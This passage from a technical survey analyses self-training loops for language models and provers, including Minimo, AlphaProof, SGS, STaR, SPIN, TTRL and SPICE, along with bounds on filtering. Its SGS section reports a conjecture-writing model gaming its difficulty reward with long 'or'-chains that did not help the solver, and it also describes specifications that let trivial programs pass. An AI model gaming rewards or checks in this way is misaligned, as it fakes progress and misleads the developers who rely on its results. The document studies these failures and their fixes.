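Schaul's imagined system for the Riemann hypothesis started with a collection of statements but no lemmas. Real systems divide the three inputs differently. Poesia and colleagues' Minimo writes its own conjectures. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learns from formal versions of existing problems (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*). *Propose, Solve, Verify* generates specifications for Rust programs. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents SGS, a method that generates conjectures meant to help with a fixed set of hard problems.

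| System | Starting model | Library | Statements used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimo | Small network with random weights | None beyond the axioms | Its own conjectures |
| AlphaProof | Pretrained language model | Mathlib, a large library that volunteers wrote for Lean | Translations of human-written problems, and variants of contest problems |
| Propose, Solve, Verify | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct | Verus's standard library | Translated human-written problems, and specifications that the model adds |
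| SGS | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, already trained to write Lean proofs | Mathlib | 3,323 translated problems, and conjectures related to them |

### Conjectures from axioms alone

Minimo's network has about 8.45 million weights, which start at random values, so it has no pretrained prior. Such a network would produce gibberish if it wrote freely. Before each symbol, a program therefore works out what could come next in a well-formed statement, and the network chooses among those options. This plays the same part as the list of legal moves in AlphaZero. Poesia and colleagues ran the loop separately for arithmetic, propositional logic and group theory, with five rounds in each:

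1. The network writes 200 conjectures, aiming for ones that it will find hard but can prove.
2. A Monte Carlo tree search tries to prove each conjecture, guided by the same network. A small proof environment called Peano lists the valid steps at every point.
3. A program rates each proved statement by how improbable the network found the proof. It labels the least probable 10% "hard", the most probable half "trivial" and the rest "easy".
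4. The network trains on the proofs and on the labelled statements.

At the start, the search proves only 10–20% of the conjectures. By the verdict bound, 200 such outcomes carry at most about 144 bits. But a failed search provides more information than its verdict because it often proves other statements along the way. If the network conjectures that 2 + 1 = 0, the search will fail but may prove that 2 + 1 = 3. Minimo then relabels the attempt as a successful proof of 2 + 1 = 3 and trains on it, a technique called *hindsight relabelling*. This gives the network hundreds of extra true statements with their proofs.

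Without hindsight relabelling, the conjectures became easy in all three domains. In arithmetic, the network proved a growing share of its own conjectures, but mostly because it was writing trivial ones. Their most common conclusion was often 0 = 0, after a string of assumptions the proof did not need.

With relabelling, the average proof of a group-theory conjecture grew from 2.67 to 5 steps, and the average arithmetic proof from 2.36 to 3.35. Minimo also got better at proving theorems it never saw in training, which people had chosen from a logic textbook and from the Natural Number Game, a game that teaches beginners to write formal proofs. Only the final arithmetic network proved that s(n) + m = s(n + m), which requires induction on the right variable. Its proof took 12 steps in the inductive case, compared with 7 in a human-written proof.

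Poesia and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is small in scale. The arithmetic test had ten problems, one of which was only to prove that xy + z equals itself. But the result shows that a loop can learn some theorem proving without human proofs, human problems or pretrained weights. The developers still supplied the axioms, the checker, the grammar and the search, and they marked which axioms the search could apply forwards from known facts and which backwards from the goal.

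Minimo cannot add what it proves to its library, so it mostly makes its conjectures harder by making them longer. In group theory, the conjecture with the longest proof in the last round was that if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))), where e is the identity element, which leaves other elements unchanged when combined with them. The nine-step proof is valid, but the theorem is useless because both sides of the conclusion equal e.

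### Statements that people wrote

AlphaProof starts from human-written problems instead. Google DeepMind fine-tuned a Gemini language model to translate about one million problems from ordinary mathematical language into Lean, according to its *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release for the paper by Hubert and colleagues, puts the number of formal statements at 80 million. If both counts refer to the same training data, the model produced an average of about 80 formal versions of each problem.

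AlphaProof then searches for a proof or a disproof of each statement in Lean, and each verified proof reinforces its language model. This works even if some translations are unfaithful. If the translator drops a condition and the statement becomes false, AlphaProof can still learn from disproving it. The human problems mainly provide a range of topics and difficulty levels that enumerating theorems at random would not.

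Google DeepMind tested AlphaProof on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for pre-university students. AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, and a separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal, but they took up to three days on a problem, while contestants have two sessions of 4.5 hours. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated millions of variants and trained on those before returning to the original. Rute (2024) relays examples of these variants from an interview with DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli, such as proving a claim only for even numbers or only for numbers below some limit.

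People translated the contest problems into Lean by hand, and some problems needed an answer before there was a statement to prove. One problem asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers with a certain property. Its Lean version includes the answer, stating that the only such pair is (1, 1). Google DeepMind's announcement credits AlphaProof with determining the answers. But a reader in a forum thread opened by Wieser (2025), *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, quotes a passage from the AlphaProof paper saying that the candidate answers came from Gemini 1.5 Pro. The developers gave Gemini access to Python and hand-written examples to follow and asked it for hundreds of candidates, while AlphaProof found the proofs.

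*Propose, Solve, Verify* uses far fewer human problems. Its main experiment begins with 274 specifications that an earlier project had translated into Verus from another verification language. A specification sets out which inputs a program must handle and what must be true of its output. In each round, a solver writes ten programs with proofs for each specification, and Verus checks them. A proposer then receives a sample of specifications, labelled by how often the solver succeeded, and writes new ones at a requested level of difficulty. The solver trains on one accepted solution per specification.

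The table shows *pass@1*, the share of problems a model solves in one attempt, averaged over five runs. The first column covers the seed problems, and the other two cover problems from outside the loop.

| Training method | Dafny2Verus (seed) | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed specifications only, with Verus | 34.5% | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| Seed and generated specifications, with Verus | 65.6% | 25.3% | 16.2% |
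| The same, but training on unchecked solutions | 31.8% | 11.3% | 7.8% |
| The same, with Verus but no difficulty labels | 60.2% | 23.0% | 13.8% |
| The same, with Verus but fixed examples for the proposer | 55.0% | 20.3% | 14.3% |

Training on generated specifications more than doubled the model's score on MBPP, but only when Verus checked the solutions. Without those checks, the model did about as well as one trained on the seed problems alone, or worse. When the proposer saw the same few examples every time, it wrote less than half as many distinct specifications.

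### Rewarding difficulty alone

In SGS, people choose the target problems, and the model writes simpler ones as steps toward solving them. Bailey and colleagues started from a large collection of competition and school problems that language models had translated into Lean. They removed problems that were easy or looked impossible to prove, which left 3,323 targets. In each round, a *Conjecturer* writes one simpler, related statement for every target that the system hasn't yet solved. A *Solver* makes eight attempts at each target and each new statement, and Lean checks the proofs.

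One part of the Conjecturer's reward, R_solve, follows the proposer's reward in the Absolute Zero Reasoner. It equals the share of attempts that fail, or zero if they all fail. SGS also gives zero to the easiest 30% of statements in each batch. When Bailey and colleagues used R_solve alone, the Conjecturer eventually learned to earn it without helping the Solver. After about 4 million generated proofs, it began to write statements whose conclusions were long chains of clauses joined by "or". Such statements rose to over 80% of its output, compared with less than 10% of the targets, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times its normal length.

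A likely reason is that "or" makes it easy to adjust difficulty. The statement "A or B or C or D" is true if any one of its parts is true. A Conjecturer can combine one provable claim with three irrelevant ones, and the Solver will succeed only when it picks the right one. Lean correctly accepts the proof, and the Conjecturer earns a high reward because the Solver's success rate is low. The Solver had many more solvable problems to train on than in the full version of SGS, but it solved fewer targets.

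To prevent this, SGS adds a *Guide*, a frozen copy of the starting model that scores each conjecture. It rates relevance to the target from 0 to 5, the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and whether any premise is redundant as 0 or 1. The score is

$$R_{\text{guide}} = \max\big(0,\ \text{relevance} + (2-\text{complexity}) + (1-\text{redundancy})\big)$$

except that it is zero whenever complexity is 3 or 4. The Conjecturer's reward is R_solve × R_guide, rescaled within each batch. Suppose the Solver proves a conjecture once in eight attempts, so R_solve is 0.875. If the conjecture has relevance 4, complexity 1 and no redundant premises, the Guide's score is 6 and the product is 5.25. A string of four unrelated claims joined by "or" earns nothing, however hard it is to prove.

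With the Guide, the conjectures kept roughly the same length and form as the targets. Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to each run to estimate the share of targets it would eventually solve. The estimate was 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it. The difference is small, since the estimate for the main run changed by 1.6% when they left out the last 30% of the data. However, the run with the Guide was also ahead at every point in training, so the advantage is probably real.

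Showing the Conjecturer a target mattered more than the Guide. When the Conjecturer only had to write an interesting theorem, with no target and no Guide, it produced plenty of hard, provable statements, but the Solver did no better than with reinforcement learning on the targets alone. The full system's estimated ceiling was about 7% higher than that baseline's. It also solved nearly 10% of the 1,346 targets that the baseline never solved. A Conjecturer that saw the targets but received no training helped until the Solver had mastered the kinds of problem it wrote.

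Bailey and colleagues also report that their 7-billion-parameter model solved more targets than a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family. However, the larger model had four attempts per target, while the smaller one had generated 6.3 million proofs by then, or about 1,900 per target if we include its attempts at the conjectures. The smaller model's progress through training is impressive, but the comparison does not show that it is the better prover.

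The name "self-guided" also understates the developers' contribution. They read the problems generated in a long trial run, looked for flaws, and rewrote the Guide's instructions to penalise them. The final instructions, which the model applies by itself, give the worst complexity ratings to unrelated claims joined by "or". GPT-4.1 mini wrote 2,048 example reviews to teach the Guide the right format. The Guide also rates relevance to targets that come from human problems, so it does not assess which theorems would be worth proving without those targets.

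### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

A checker compares a proof with a formal statement and has no access to what the author of the statement meant. Goldbach's conjecture, a famous open problem, is that every even number n greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The formal version should state that for every such n,

$$\exists p,q:\ \mathrm{Prime}(p)\land \mathrm{Prime}(q)\land p+q=n$$

Now suppose a translator writes an "if … then" in place of the second "and":

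$$\exists p,q:\ \big(\mathrm{Prime}(p)\land \mathrm{Prime}(q)\big)\rightarrow p+q=n$$

This only claims that there are two numbers that add up to n *if* they are both prime. If p = q = 4, the condition fails because 4 is not prime, so the "if … then" statement is true for every n. Any sound checker will accept this one-line proof, but it does not prove Goldbach's conjecture, which is still open.

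The same thing can happen with programs. One specification in *Propose, Solve, Verify* is for a program that finds the largest element in a non-empty list. It requires that no element is larger than the result and that the result is in the list. If a proposer left out the second condition, a program could return 2,147,483,647 every time, because that is the largest value the number type allows. Verus would accept this program, and the solver would train on it as a correct solution.

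Filters for bad statements catch only some of these errors. *Propose, Solve, Verify* tests each new specification by attaching it to an empty program and telling Verus not to check the program. This finds specifications that Verus cannot read, which were about half of the distinct ones. The test cannot show that a specification is logically consistent, although that is one of its intended purposes. A specification that requires the input list to be both empty and non-empty would pass, and any program would then satisfy it.

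Bailey and colleagues put more effort into filtering. They discarded a problem if another prover could prove its negation, then asked GPT-5 mini to flag any remaining problems that were impossible to prove. Both steps are designed to catch false statements, so they would miss one like the mis-stated Goldbach conjecture, which is true. They even told GPT-5 mini to keep problems whose premises contradict each other, since anything follows from a contradiction. They had also removed problems that existing provers found easy, which would eliminate many trivial mistakes but not a contradiction that is hard to spot. Some of the 3,323 targets may therefore differ in meaning from the original problems, and a proof of one would still count towards the solve rate.

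Even careful researchers make such mistakes. Poesia and colleagues describe one of Minimo's domains as group theory, but their axioms include commutativity, so Minimo could prove statements that don't hold for all groups. In the appendix's list of test problems, the entry named for the theorem s(n) = n + 1 instead contains the statement 0 · m = 0. This may be only a typing error, but a proof checker could not have caught it, because 0 · m = 0 is also a valid theorem.

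Mistranslated theorem statements do less damage in training than in testing if the aim is to learn to prove theorems. A valid proof of an unintended theorem is still an example of valid reasoning, so AlphaProof could learn from imperfect translations. In a test, the same mistake gives a model credit for a problem it didn't solve. For a model that writes programs, specification errors are also harmful in training, because the model learns to write code that meets the specification but doesn't do what the user wanted.

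## Prompt sets, seed examples and documents

AlphaProof found its own proofs, but its problems came mostly from people. Most self-training loops for language models also use some outside text. The Absolute Zero Reasoner needed only one seed triplet, while other loops use thousands of questions, example responses or web documents. An answer key shows which attempts are correct, and a demonstration gives the model a response to imitate. A model can still learn a good deal from a question that comes with neither.

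Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) rank loops in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* by how much work people have to keep doing. The levels run from L0, where people judge individual attempts, to L4, where the model, its tasks, its environments and its rewards all develop together. They stress that a high-ranking loop can still use human goals, data or tools, so the ranking doesn't measure how much human text a loop takes in. A loop that writes its own questions about 20,000 web documents would rank above one that relies on a human answer key, even if the first loop takes in far more human text.

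### Questions with correct answers

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, built a loop around questions whose answers they already had. They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and about ten worked examples of how to reason towards an answer. Each round has four steps:

1. The model reads the worked examples and a question, then writes its reasoning and an answer.
2. A program keeps the attempt if the answer matches the key.
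3. If the answer is wrong, the model tries again with the correct answer in its prompt as a hint.
4. Training starts afresh from the original GPT-J, using all the reasoning that led to a correct answer but leaving out the hints.

Without the hints, a question that the model always gets wrong contributes nothing, and the loop stops improving once the model can't solve any new questions.

| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
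|---|---|---|
| GPT-J with worked examples, no training | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| GPT-J trained to give the answer directly | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

CommonsenseQA contains multiple-choice questions about everyday life, and GSM8K contains school word problems. Direct training and STaR used the same answer key, so STaR's advantage came from the ten worked examples and the reasoning that the model wrote itself.

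CommonsenseQA has 9,741 training questions with five options each, so each answer carries at most log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, and the whole answer key at most 2.8 kilobytes. Filtering against the key checks only the answer, so a model that guesses among the five options passes a fifth of the time, whatever reasoning it writes. Zelikman and colleagues found correct answers whose only justification was that the question implied them. When they sampled more varied attempts, more bad reasoning passed the filter and the resulting models were worse.

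Although there were only a few worked examples, keeping them in the prompts during fine-tuning raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 60.9% to 68.8% without hints, and from 69.9% to 72.5% with hints. *EpiCaR* (2026), which still uses STaR as its main baseline, reports that training only for accuracy often makes a model's confidence a poorer guide to whether it is right.

### Demonstrations to imitate

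A demonstration supplies a whole response instead of just the final answer. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) presents SPIN, a method built around demonstrations. SPIN used 50,000 prompts and responses from UltraChat200k, a collection on which its starting model, zephyr-7b-sft-full, had already been trained. In each round, the current model answers every prompt, and the next model is trained to give the collection's response a higher probability relative to the current model's response.

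Let f(x, y) be a score for response y to prompt x. If y comes from the collection and y′ from the current model, SPIN looks for the scores that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f(x,y)-f(x,y')\big)\big], \qquad \ell(t)=\log(1+e^{-t})$$

The loss is small when the demonstrations score well above the model's responses. Because ℓ is convex, the average loss is at least ℓ applied to the average gap between the two scores. If the model's responses already have the same distribution as the demonstrations, the average gap is zero for every f, so no f can bring the loss below ℓ(0). Giving every response the same score already achieves ℓ(0), so training has nothing left to correct. Chen and colleagues prove that SPIN reaches its optimum only when the two distributions match.

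The best SPIN can do is therefore to match the distribution of the demonstrations. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same responses has the same limit, because matching that distribution exactly minimises the imitation loss, but SPIN gets closer to it. Using responses the model had already trained on, SPIN raised its average on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of standard tests, from 58.14 to 63.16, while further ordinary fine-tuning left its scores flat or lower.

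Chen and colleagues describe SPIN as improvement without additional human data. That is accurate if the 50,000 demonstrations count as part of the loop, but every update depends on them. The demonstrations may also not all be human-written. One of the paper's "ground truth" responses begins "I don't have access to current data", which sounds like another chatbot. If so, part of SPIN's external signal comes from a different model.

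### Seed instructions and seed judgements

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) used human text mainly to start the loop. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written instructions with responses, and on 1,630 example judgements of responses. People had only ranked the responses in the judgement set, so Yuan and colleagues had a model write scores and reasons and kept those that agreed with the human ranking, much as STaR keeps only reasoning that reaches the known correct answer.

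The loop then runs as follows:

1. A separate, fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, reads eight example prompts, six of them from the human seed set, and writes a new one.
2. The model in training writes four responses.
3. The same model scores each response out of 5 according to written criteria, such as relevance and clarity. It does this three times, and a program averages the scores.
4. Training makes the highest-scoring response more likely relative to the lowest-scoring one.

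After training on the seeds alone, the model beat GPT-4 Turbo in 9.94% of comparisons, with GPT-4 as the judge. This rose to 15.38% after one round of the loop and 20.44% after two. The model did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that the method mainly helps a model make better use of its existing knowledge. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier self-rewarding methods also do poorly in mathematics. Its method has the model judge individual steps instead.

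When Yuan and colleagues left out the seed judgements, the initial model followed instructions about equally well. These examples made it a better judge but do not seem to have taught it to write better responses. In another test, the model in training wrote the new prompts itself, so Llama 2-Chat was not essential. The main run was also influenced from outside by Claude 2, which compared successive versions of the model on 253 validation examples to decide when training should stop.

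*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a version with no seed judgements or written criteria. The reward for a response is the log-probability the model assigns to it, so "better" means only more likely under the model.

### Questions without answers

Zelikman and colleagues suggested in 2022 that a majority vote could replace STaR's answer key. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this with reinforcement learning. The model trains on the questions of the test it is about to take, hence the name "test-time reinforcement learning", but it never sees the correct answers.

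1. The model writes 64 responses to a question.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each response and takes a majority vote.
3. Responses with the winning answer earn 1, and the rest earn 0.
4. A reinforcement-learning update uses 32 of the responses, and the updated model votes again when the question next comes up.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME (from about 4 of the 30 problems to about 12) and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A smaller model's average accuracy on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions ended more than 20 points above that of its original majority vote, so the gains went beyond what the first vote could have taught. The vote can also reinforce errors, and *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which a popular wrong answer wins more of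 the vote each round. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the field has lacked a formal account of when such votes are reliable.

Zuo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same MATH-500 questions with the true answer key, to find out how much the missing answers would have helped. The learning curves with and without the key were close together, so on this test the key added little to what the questions and the model already provided. This may not hold for tests on which the vote is usually wrong.

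Training on one test also raised scores on the others, so the model was not just settling on answers to particular questions.

### What a question reveals by itself

A set of questions shows which topics matter. *Learning on the Job* (2025) uses test questions only to select relevant practice tasks from a larger collection. With Qwen3-8B, this worked better than majority-vote training on most benchmarks. Training on the selected tasks first and then by majority vote gave the best results on every mathematics benchmark. The test questions helped even though the model did not practise on them, but the practice tasks were themselves external text.

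Question sets also fix the difficulty, which a proposer sets in loops such as R-Zero. Zuo and colleagues divided MATH-500 into its five difficulty levels and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each.

| Level | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Average length before | Average length after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 25.9% | 71.2% | 2,339 tokens | 624 tokens |
| 2 | 33.0% | 76.2% | 2,125 tokens | 614 tokens |
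| 3 | 36.3% | 76.3% | 2,121 tokens | 672 tokens |
| 4 | 32.5% | 58.7% | 1,775 tokens | 784 tokens |
| 5 (hardest) | 22.3% | 39.2% | 1,751 tokens | 985 tokens |

Zuo and colleagues attribute the smaller gains on hard questions to gaps in what the base model knows. But before training, the model did worse on the easiest questions than on those at level 4, so difficulty can't explain all of its mistakes. Its responses to easy questions were also nearly four times as long as after training, and the software cut off responses at 3,072 tokens. The model was probably losing many marks by rambling or by failing to state a final answer clearly. Much of the improvement on easy questions may therefore have come from learning to finish its responses with a clear answer.

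A question can also reveal the form of its answer. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Anyone who knows this needs at most about 10 more bits per answer, so the answer key for all 30 problems contains at most about 37 bytes. Majority voting also depends on answers that a program can compare. It would fail on 64 essays about the causes of a war, because every essay would be different and none would get more than one vote.

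A question from a published test also comes with an assurance that it has an answer. "What is the largest prime number?" has none, but a vote among the model's answers would still select one, and the loop would reward the model for repeating it. Contest organisers remove such questions before publishing a test, so a loop that writes its own questions needs another way to catch them.

A prompt set doesn't provide facts that its questions leave out. A well-posed mathematics problem determines its answer, so a model that gets it wrong may only lack the necessary computation. From the question "What is the melting point of gallium?", a model can learn that gallium has a melting point and that someone cares about it, but the answer, about 30 °C, has to come from elsewhere. The TTRL results fit this distinction. Across six models, the gains on MATH-500 ranged from 7.0 to 40.3 points. On GPQA-Diamond,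 whose science questions depend more on specialist knowledge, the changes ranged from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 4.9. One model began at 24.9% on GPQA, about what guessing among four options would achieve, and a vote among guesses carries almost no information about the correct answer.

### Documents that only the proposer reads

Documents can supply such facts. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, gave a proposer access to web documents and hid them from the solver. One model plays both roles:

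1. The software picks a passage at random from 20,000 documents, half of them about mathematics and half on general subjects.
2. The proposer reads the passage, writes a question and takes the answer from the text. The question either has four options or asks for a short answer, such as a number.
3. The solver answers the question eight times without seeing the passage.
4. A program compares the answers with the proposer's. The solver earns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
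5. The proposer earns most when half of the answers match, and loses 0.1 for a question that the program cannot read.

If the solver succeeds with frequency p, the proposer's reward for a valid question is

$$r = \exp\left(-\frac{\big(p(1-p)-0.25\big)^2}{0.02}\right)$$

This gives 1 at a success rate of one in two, 0.82 at one in four and 0.37 at one in eight.

One passage gave the diameters of the Sun and Moon and the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Early in training, the proposer generated a question about the Moon's diameter. Later, it generated one about an alien planet whose moon, 374,000 km away, exactly covers a star the size of the Sun. The question was how far away the star is. The solver had to recall the Sun's diameter and set up a proportion, which gives about 149.7 million km. The answer from the passage was 149.6 million km.

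Liu and colleagues give two reasons for using documents. First, a model that trains on its own unchecked questions and answers will amplify its factual errors. Second, they argue that when the proposer knows only what the solver knows, which they call information symmetry, it cannot pose a real challenge, and its questions become simpler and more repetitive. A passage from a document gives the proposer answers that the solver may not have.

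The argument about symmetry is too general, because shared knowledge is a problem mainly when the model also has to produce the answer key, as in R-Zero. AlphaZero and the Absolute Zero Reasoner each use one network for both roles, but they can still challenge themselves because the game rules determine who wins and Python checks the answers.

To see whether SPICE's proposer kept challenging the solver, Liu and colleagues compared versions from different points in training. A solver frozen at step 200 answered 55% of questions correctly at first, but only 35% of those from later proposers. When they froze the proposer instead, later solvers raised the success rate from 55% to 85%. Both roles therefore improved, but the comparison doesn't show that a proposer without documents would have stopped improving, because they don't report the same test without documents.

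The table shows average scores on eleven benchmarks. The "stronger proposer" is Qwen3-32B-Instruct, which read the same documents but did not train.

| Starting model | Before training | R-Zero, no documents | Stronger proposer, fixed | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.8 | 39.5 | 43.0 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 43.0 | 46.3 | 45.6 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.0 | 25.2 |
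| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 28.2 | 32.4 |

SPICE beat R-Zero by 2.4 to 5.4 points, but the two also differ in their reward formulas, training algorithms and number of rounds. Comparing SPICE with and without its documents is a better test of their effect. On Qwen3-4B-Base, SPICE scored 43.9 with documents and 40.7 without them, a difference of 3.2 points. The version without documents still scored 4.9 points above the base model, so more than half of the gain did not depend on them.

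Liu and colleagues also varied the subject of the documents. The averages below come from their individual benchmark scores. For the mathematics-only version, they report an overall average of 43.2, but the eleven scores average 45.0.

| Version of Qwen3-4B-Base | Mathematics (7 tests) | General reasoning (4 tests) | All 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.3 | 27.9 | 35.8 |
| R-Zero, no documents | 45.0 | 29.9 | 39.5 |
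| SPICE, general documents only | 44.4 | 37.0 | 41.7 |
| SPICE, mathematics documents only | 53.6 | 29.8 | 45.0 |
| SPICE, both | 50.6 | 35.0 | 44.9 |

With only mathematics documents, SPICE did no better than R-Zero on general reasoning, and with only general documents, it did no better on mathematics. The documents gave an advantage only in their own subject, which supports the view that they add something specific and do not just keep the loop varied. Mathematics documents alone did as well overall as both collections combined, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that the combination gives the best overall result.

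It is less certain whether SPICE taught the model new facts, because part of the improvement came from the form of the questions. With the same documents, a version that wrote only multiple-choice questions scored 41.8 on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice benchmark, while a version that wrote only short-answer questions scored 34.2.

The solver also has limited access to the facts in a passage, because it receives only a question and a verdict on each answer. If a question about the Moon's diameter has four options, a solver guessing at random will pick the right number a quarter of the time, and the reward can then reinforce it. If the question has no options and all eight answers are wrong, the solver learns nothing from it.

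Liu and colleagues' claim that the documents ensure factual accuracy is too strong, because the proposer extracts the answer and nothing checks that it read the passage correctly. The web page itself can also be wrong. In either case, the program would compare the solver's answer with the wrong target, as it would with a mistranslated theorem.

### How much outside data is enough

Zenil and colleagues work out how much outside data a loop needs when it mixes that data directly with its own output. Let P be a fixed outside distribution of text and Q_t the model's distribution after t rounds. In each round, a share α_t of the training data comes from P and the rest from the model, and the next model copies the mixture exactly:

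$$Q_{t+1} = \alpha_t P + (1-\alpha_t)\,Q_t$$

Subtracting P from both sides gives Q_{t+1} − P = (1 − α_t)(Q_t − P). Each round therefore multiplies the remaining error by 1 − α_t, the share of the data that the model generated.

Suppose the outside share is 1/(t+2), so it is a half in the first round, then a third, then a quarter. After t rounds, the fraction of the initial error that remains is

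$$\frac12\cdot\frac23\cdot\frac34\cdots\frac{t}{t+1} = \frac{1}{t+1}$$

The error vanishes in the long run, even though the outside share does too. Now suppose the share is 1/(t+2)², which begins with a quarter, a ninth and a sixteenth. Since 1 − 1/n² equals (n−1)/n times (n+1)/n, most of the terms again cancel:

$$\frac34\cdot\frac89\cdot\frac{15}{16}\cdots = \frac{1}{t+1}\cdot\frac{t+2}{2} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac12$$

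Half of the initial error remains for ever.

For example, suppose the outside text answers a question correctly 90% of the time and the model does so 30% of the time. If outside text makes up 1/(t+2) of the data in round t, the model reaches 89.4% after 99 rounds. If the share is 1/(t+2)², the model reaches only 59.7% and will never pass 60%. The difference comes from the sum of the shares over all rounds, which grows without limit for 1/(t+2) but never exceeds about 0.64 for 1/(t+2)². In the second case, the loop never receives enough outside data to fill a single round, however long it runs.

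A real loop draws a finite number of samples, N_t, in each round, which adds random error. Zenil and colleagues show that the total error still vanishes if the outside shares, α_t, sum to infinity and the number of outside examples per round, N_t α_t, grows without limit. The outside share can therefore shrink towards zero, but the number of outside examples has to keep rising. For example, a share of 1/(t+2) and (t+2)² samples give t+2 outside examples in each round.

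The calculation assumes that P is the right target and that the loop can draw fresh samples from it indefinitely. SPICE had only 20,000 documents and used each several times. The mixture also moves every part of the model's distribution towards P at the same rate, whereas a neural network may learn a common pattern quickly and a rare fact slowly or not at all. A loop that follows the formula can at best match P.

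Zenil and colleagues point out that much outside influence does not come as a share of the training data. In TTRL and SPICE, the model writes every response it trains on, so by the formula the outside share is zero and the initial error should never shrink. Models trained with both methods still improved, because outside text can determine which questions a model practises on and, in SPICE, which answers earn a reward.

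## Filters, reward formulas and developers' choices

A developer can steer a self-training loop without giving it any text. Suppose a model writes eight answers to each question and a program deletes all but the shortest. The model wrote every remaining word, yet the next model trained on those answers will learn to give shorter ones. Loops contain many such rules, and researchers who claim that a model learns from "zero data" do not usually count them.

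### How far a filter moves a model

Let p(x) be the probability that the model writes text x, and let A be the set of texts that a filter keeps. If the filter keeps a fraction a of the samples, each surviving text becomes 1/a times as likely as before. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the kept distribution from the original is therefore

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_A\,\|\,p)=\sum_{x\in A}\frac{p(x)}{a}\,\log_2\frac{p(x)/a}{p(x)}=\log_2\frac1a$$

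Keeping one sample in eight moves the distribution 3 bits. In the earlier arithmetic example, a checker that deletes every "12", which makes up seven answers in ten, moves the distribution 1.74 bits, and one that deletes every "15" moves it 0.51 bits. The formula measures the distance moved, not whether the move is an improvement.

The formula assumes that the text alone determines whether the filter keeps it. If the filter keeps text x with probability s(x), and a is the overall fraction kept, the divergence is the average of log₂(s(x)/a) over the kept texts, which cannot exceed log₂(1/a). A filter that keeps one text in eight at random has s(x) = a for every text, so it does not change the distribution on average. If a model's scores rise under random rewards, the cause must be the pretrained model or the training algorithm.

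### Filters that a model could apply itself

One filter on a model's predictions of what a program will print might keep the shortest eighth of the answers. Another might keep the answers that match Python's output. If those are also one in eight, both filters move the distribution by 3 bits.

The model can judge roughly how long an answer is, so it could apply the length filter itself, and only the rule came from outside. The model cannot reliably predict Python's verdicts, each of which can carry up to 0.54 bits by the verdict bound.

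The length rule is still an external signal, because nothing in the model's output distribution determines whether to favor short or long answers. A developer had to choose, and that choice supplies one bit of information. If the filter then selects 2,000 texts, the resulting dataset lies 6,000 bits from an unfiltered one. A very small amount of outside information can therefore cause a very large shift in the dataset.

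### Repeated selection and the curator's preferences

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens when selection continues for many rounds, in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. Their motivating case is an image generator that offers four pictures, of which the user picks one. The chosen pictures then become training data for the next generator. In their model, a curator sees K samples and picks sample k with probability

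$$\frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{r(x_j)}}$$

where r(x) measures how much the curator likes x. Selection multiplies the probability of any sample by less than K, so one round moves the distribution by less than log₂ K bits, or 2 bits for a choice among four.

When K is very large, each round multiplies the probability of x by e^{r(x)} and rescales. If a tenth of a model's outputs have a reward one unit higher than the rest, the odds of a higher-reward output start at 1 to 9 and grow by a factor of e each round, so after five rounds these outputs make up 94% of the total. Ferbach and colleagues show that t such rounds give the same result as reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training a model on people's preferences, with a penalty of strength 1/t for departing from the starting model. The curator's choices produce this result without anyone having to write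 down or compute the reward.

They also prove that the model converges to its own starting distribution restricted to the outputs with the highest reward. If those outputs had a combined probability of one in 1,024 at the start, the distribution shifts by 10 bits in total, however many rounds follow. Selection alone cannot produce an output that had zero probability at the start, and the only variety it leaves is among the highest-reward outputs. The proof assumes that the model can represent any distribution and learns it exactly. A neural network learns from finite samples and generalises, so it may also start to produce outputs that it would hardly ever have produced before.

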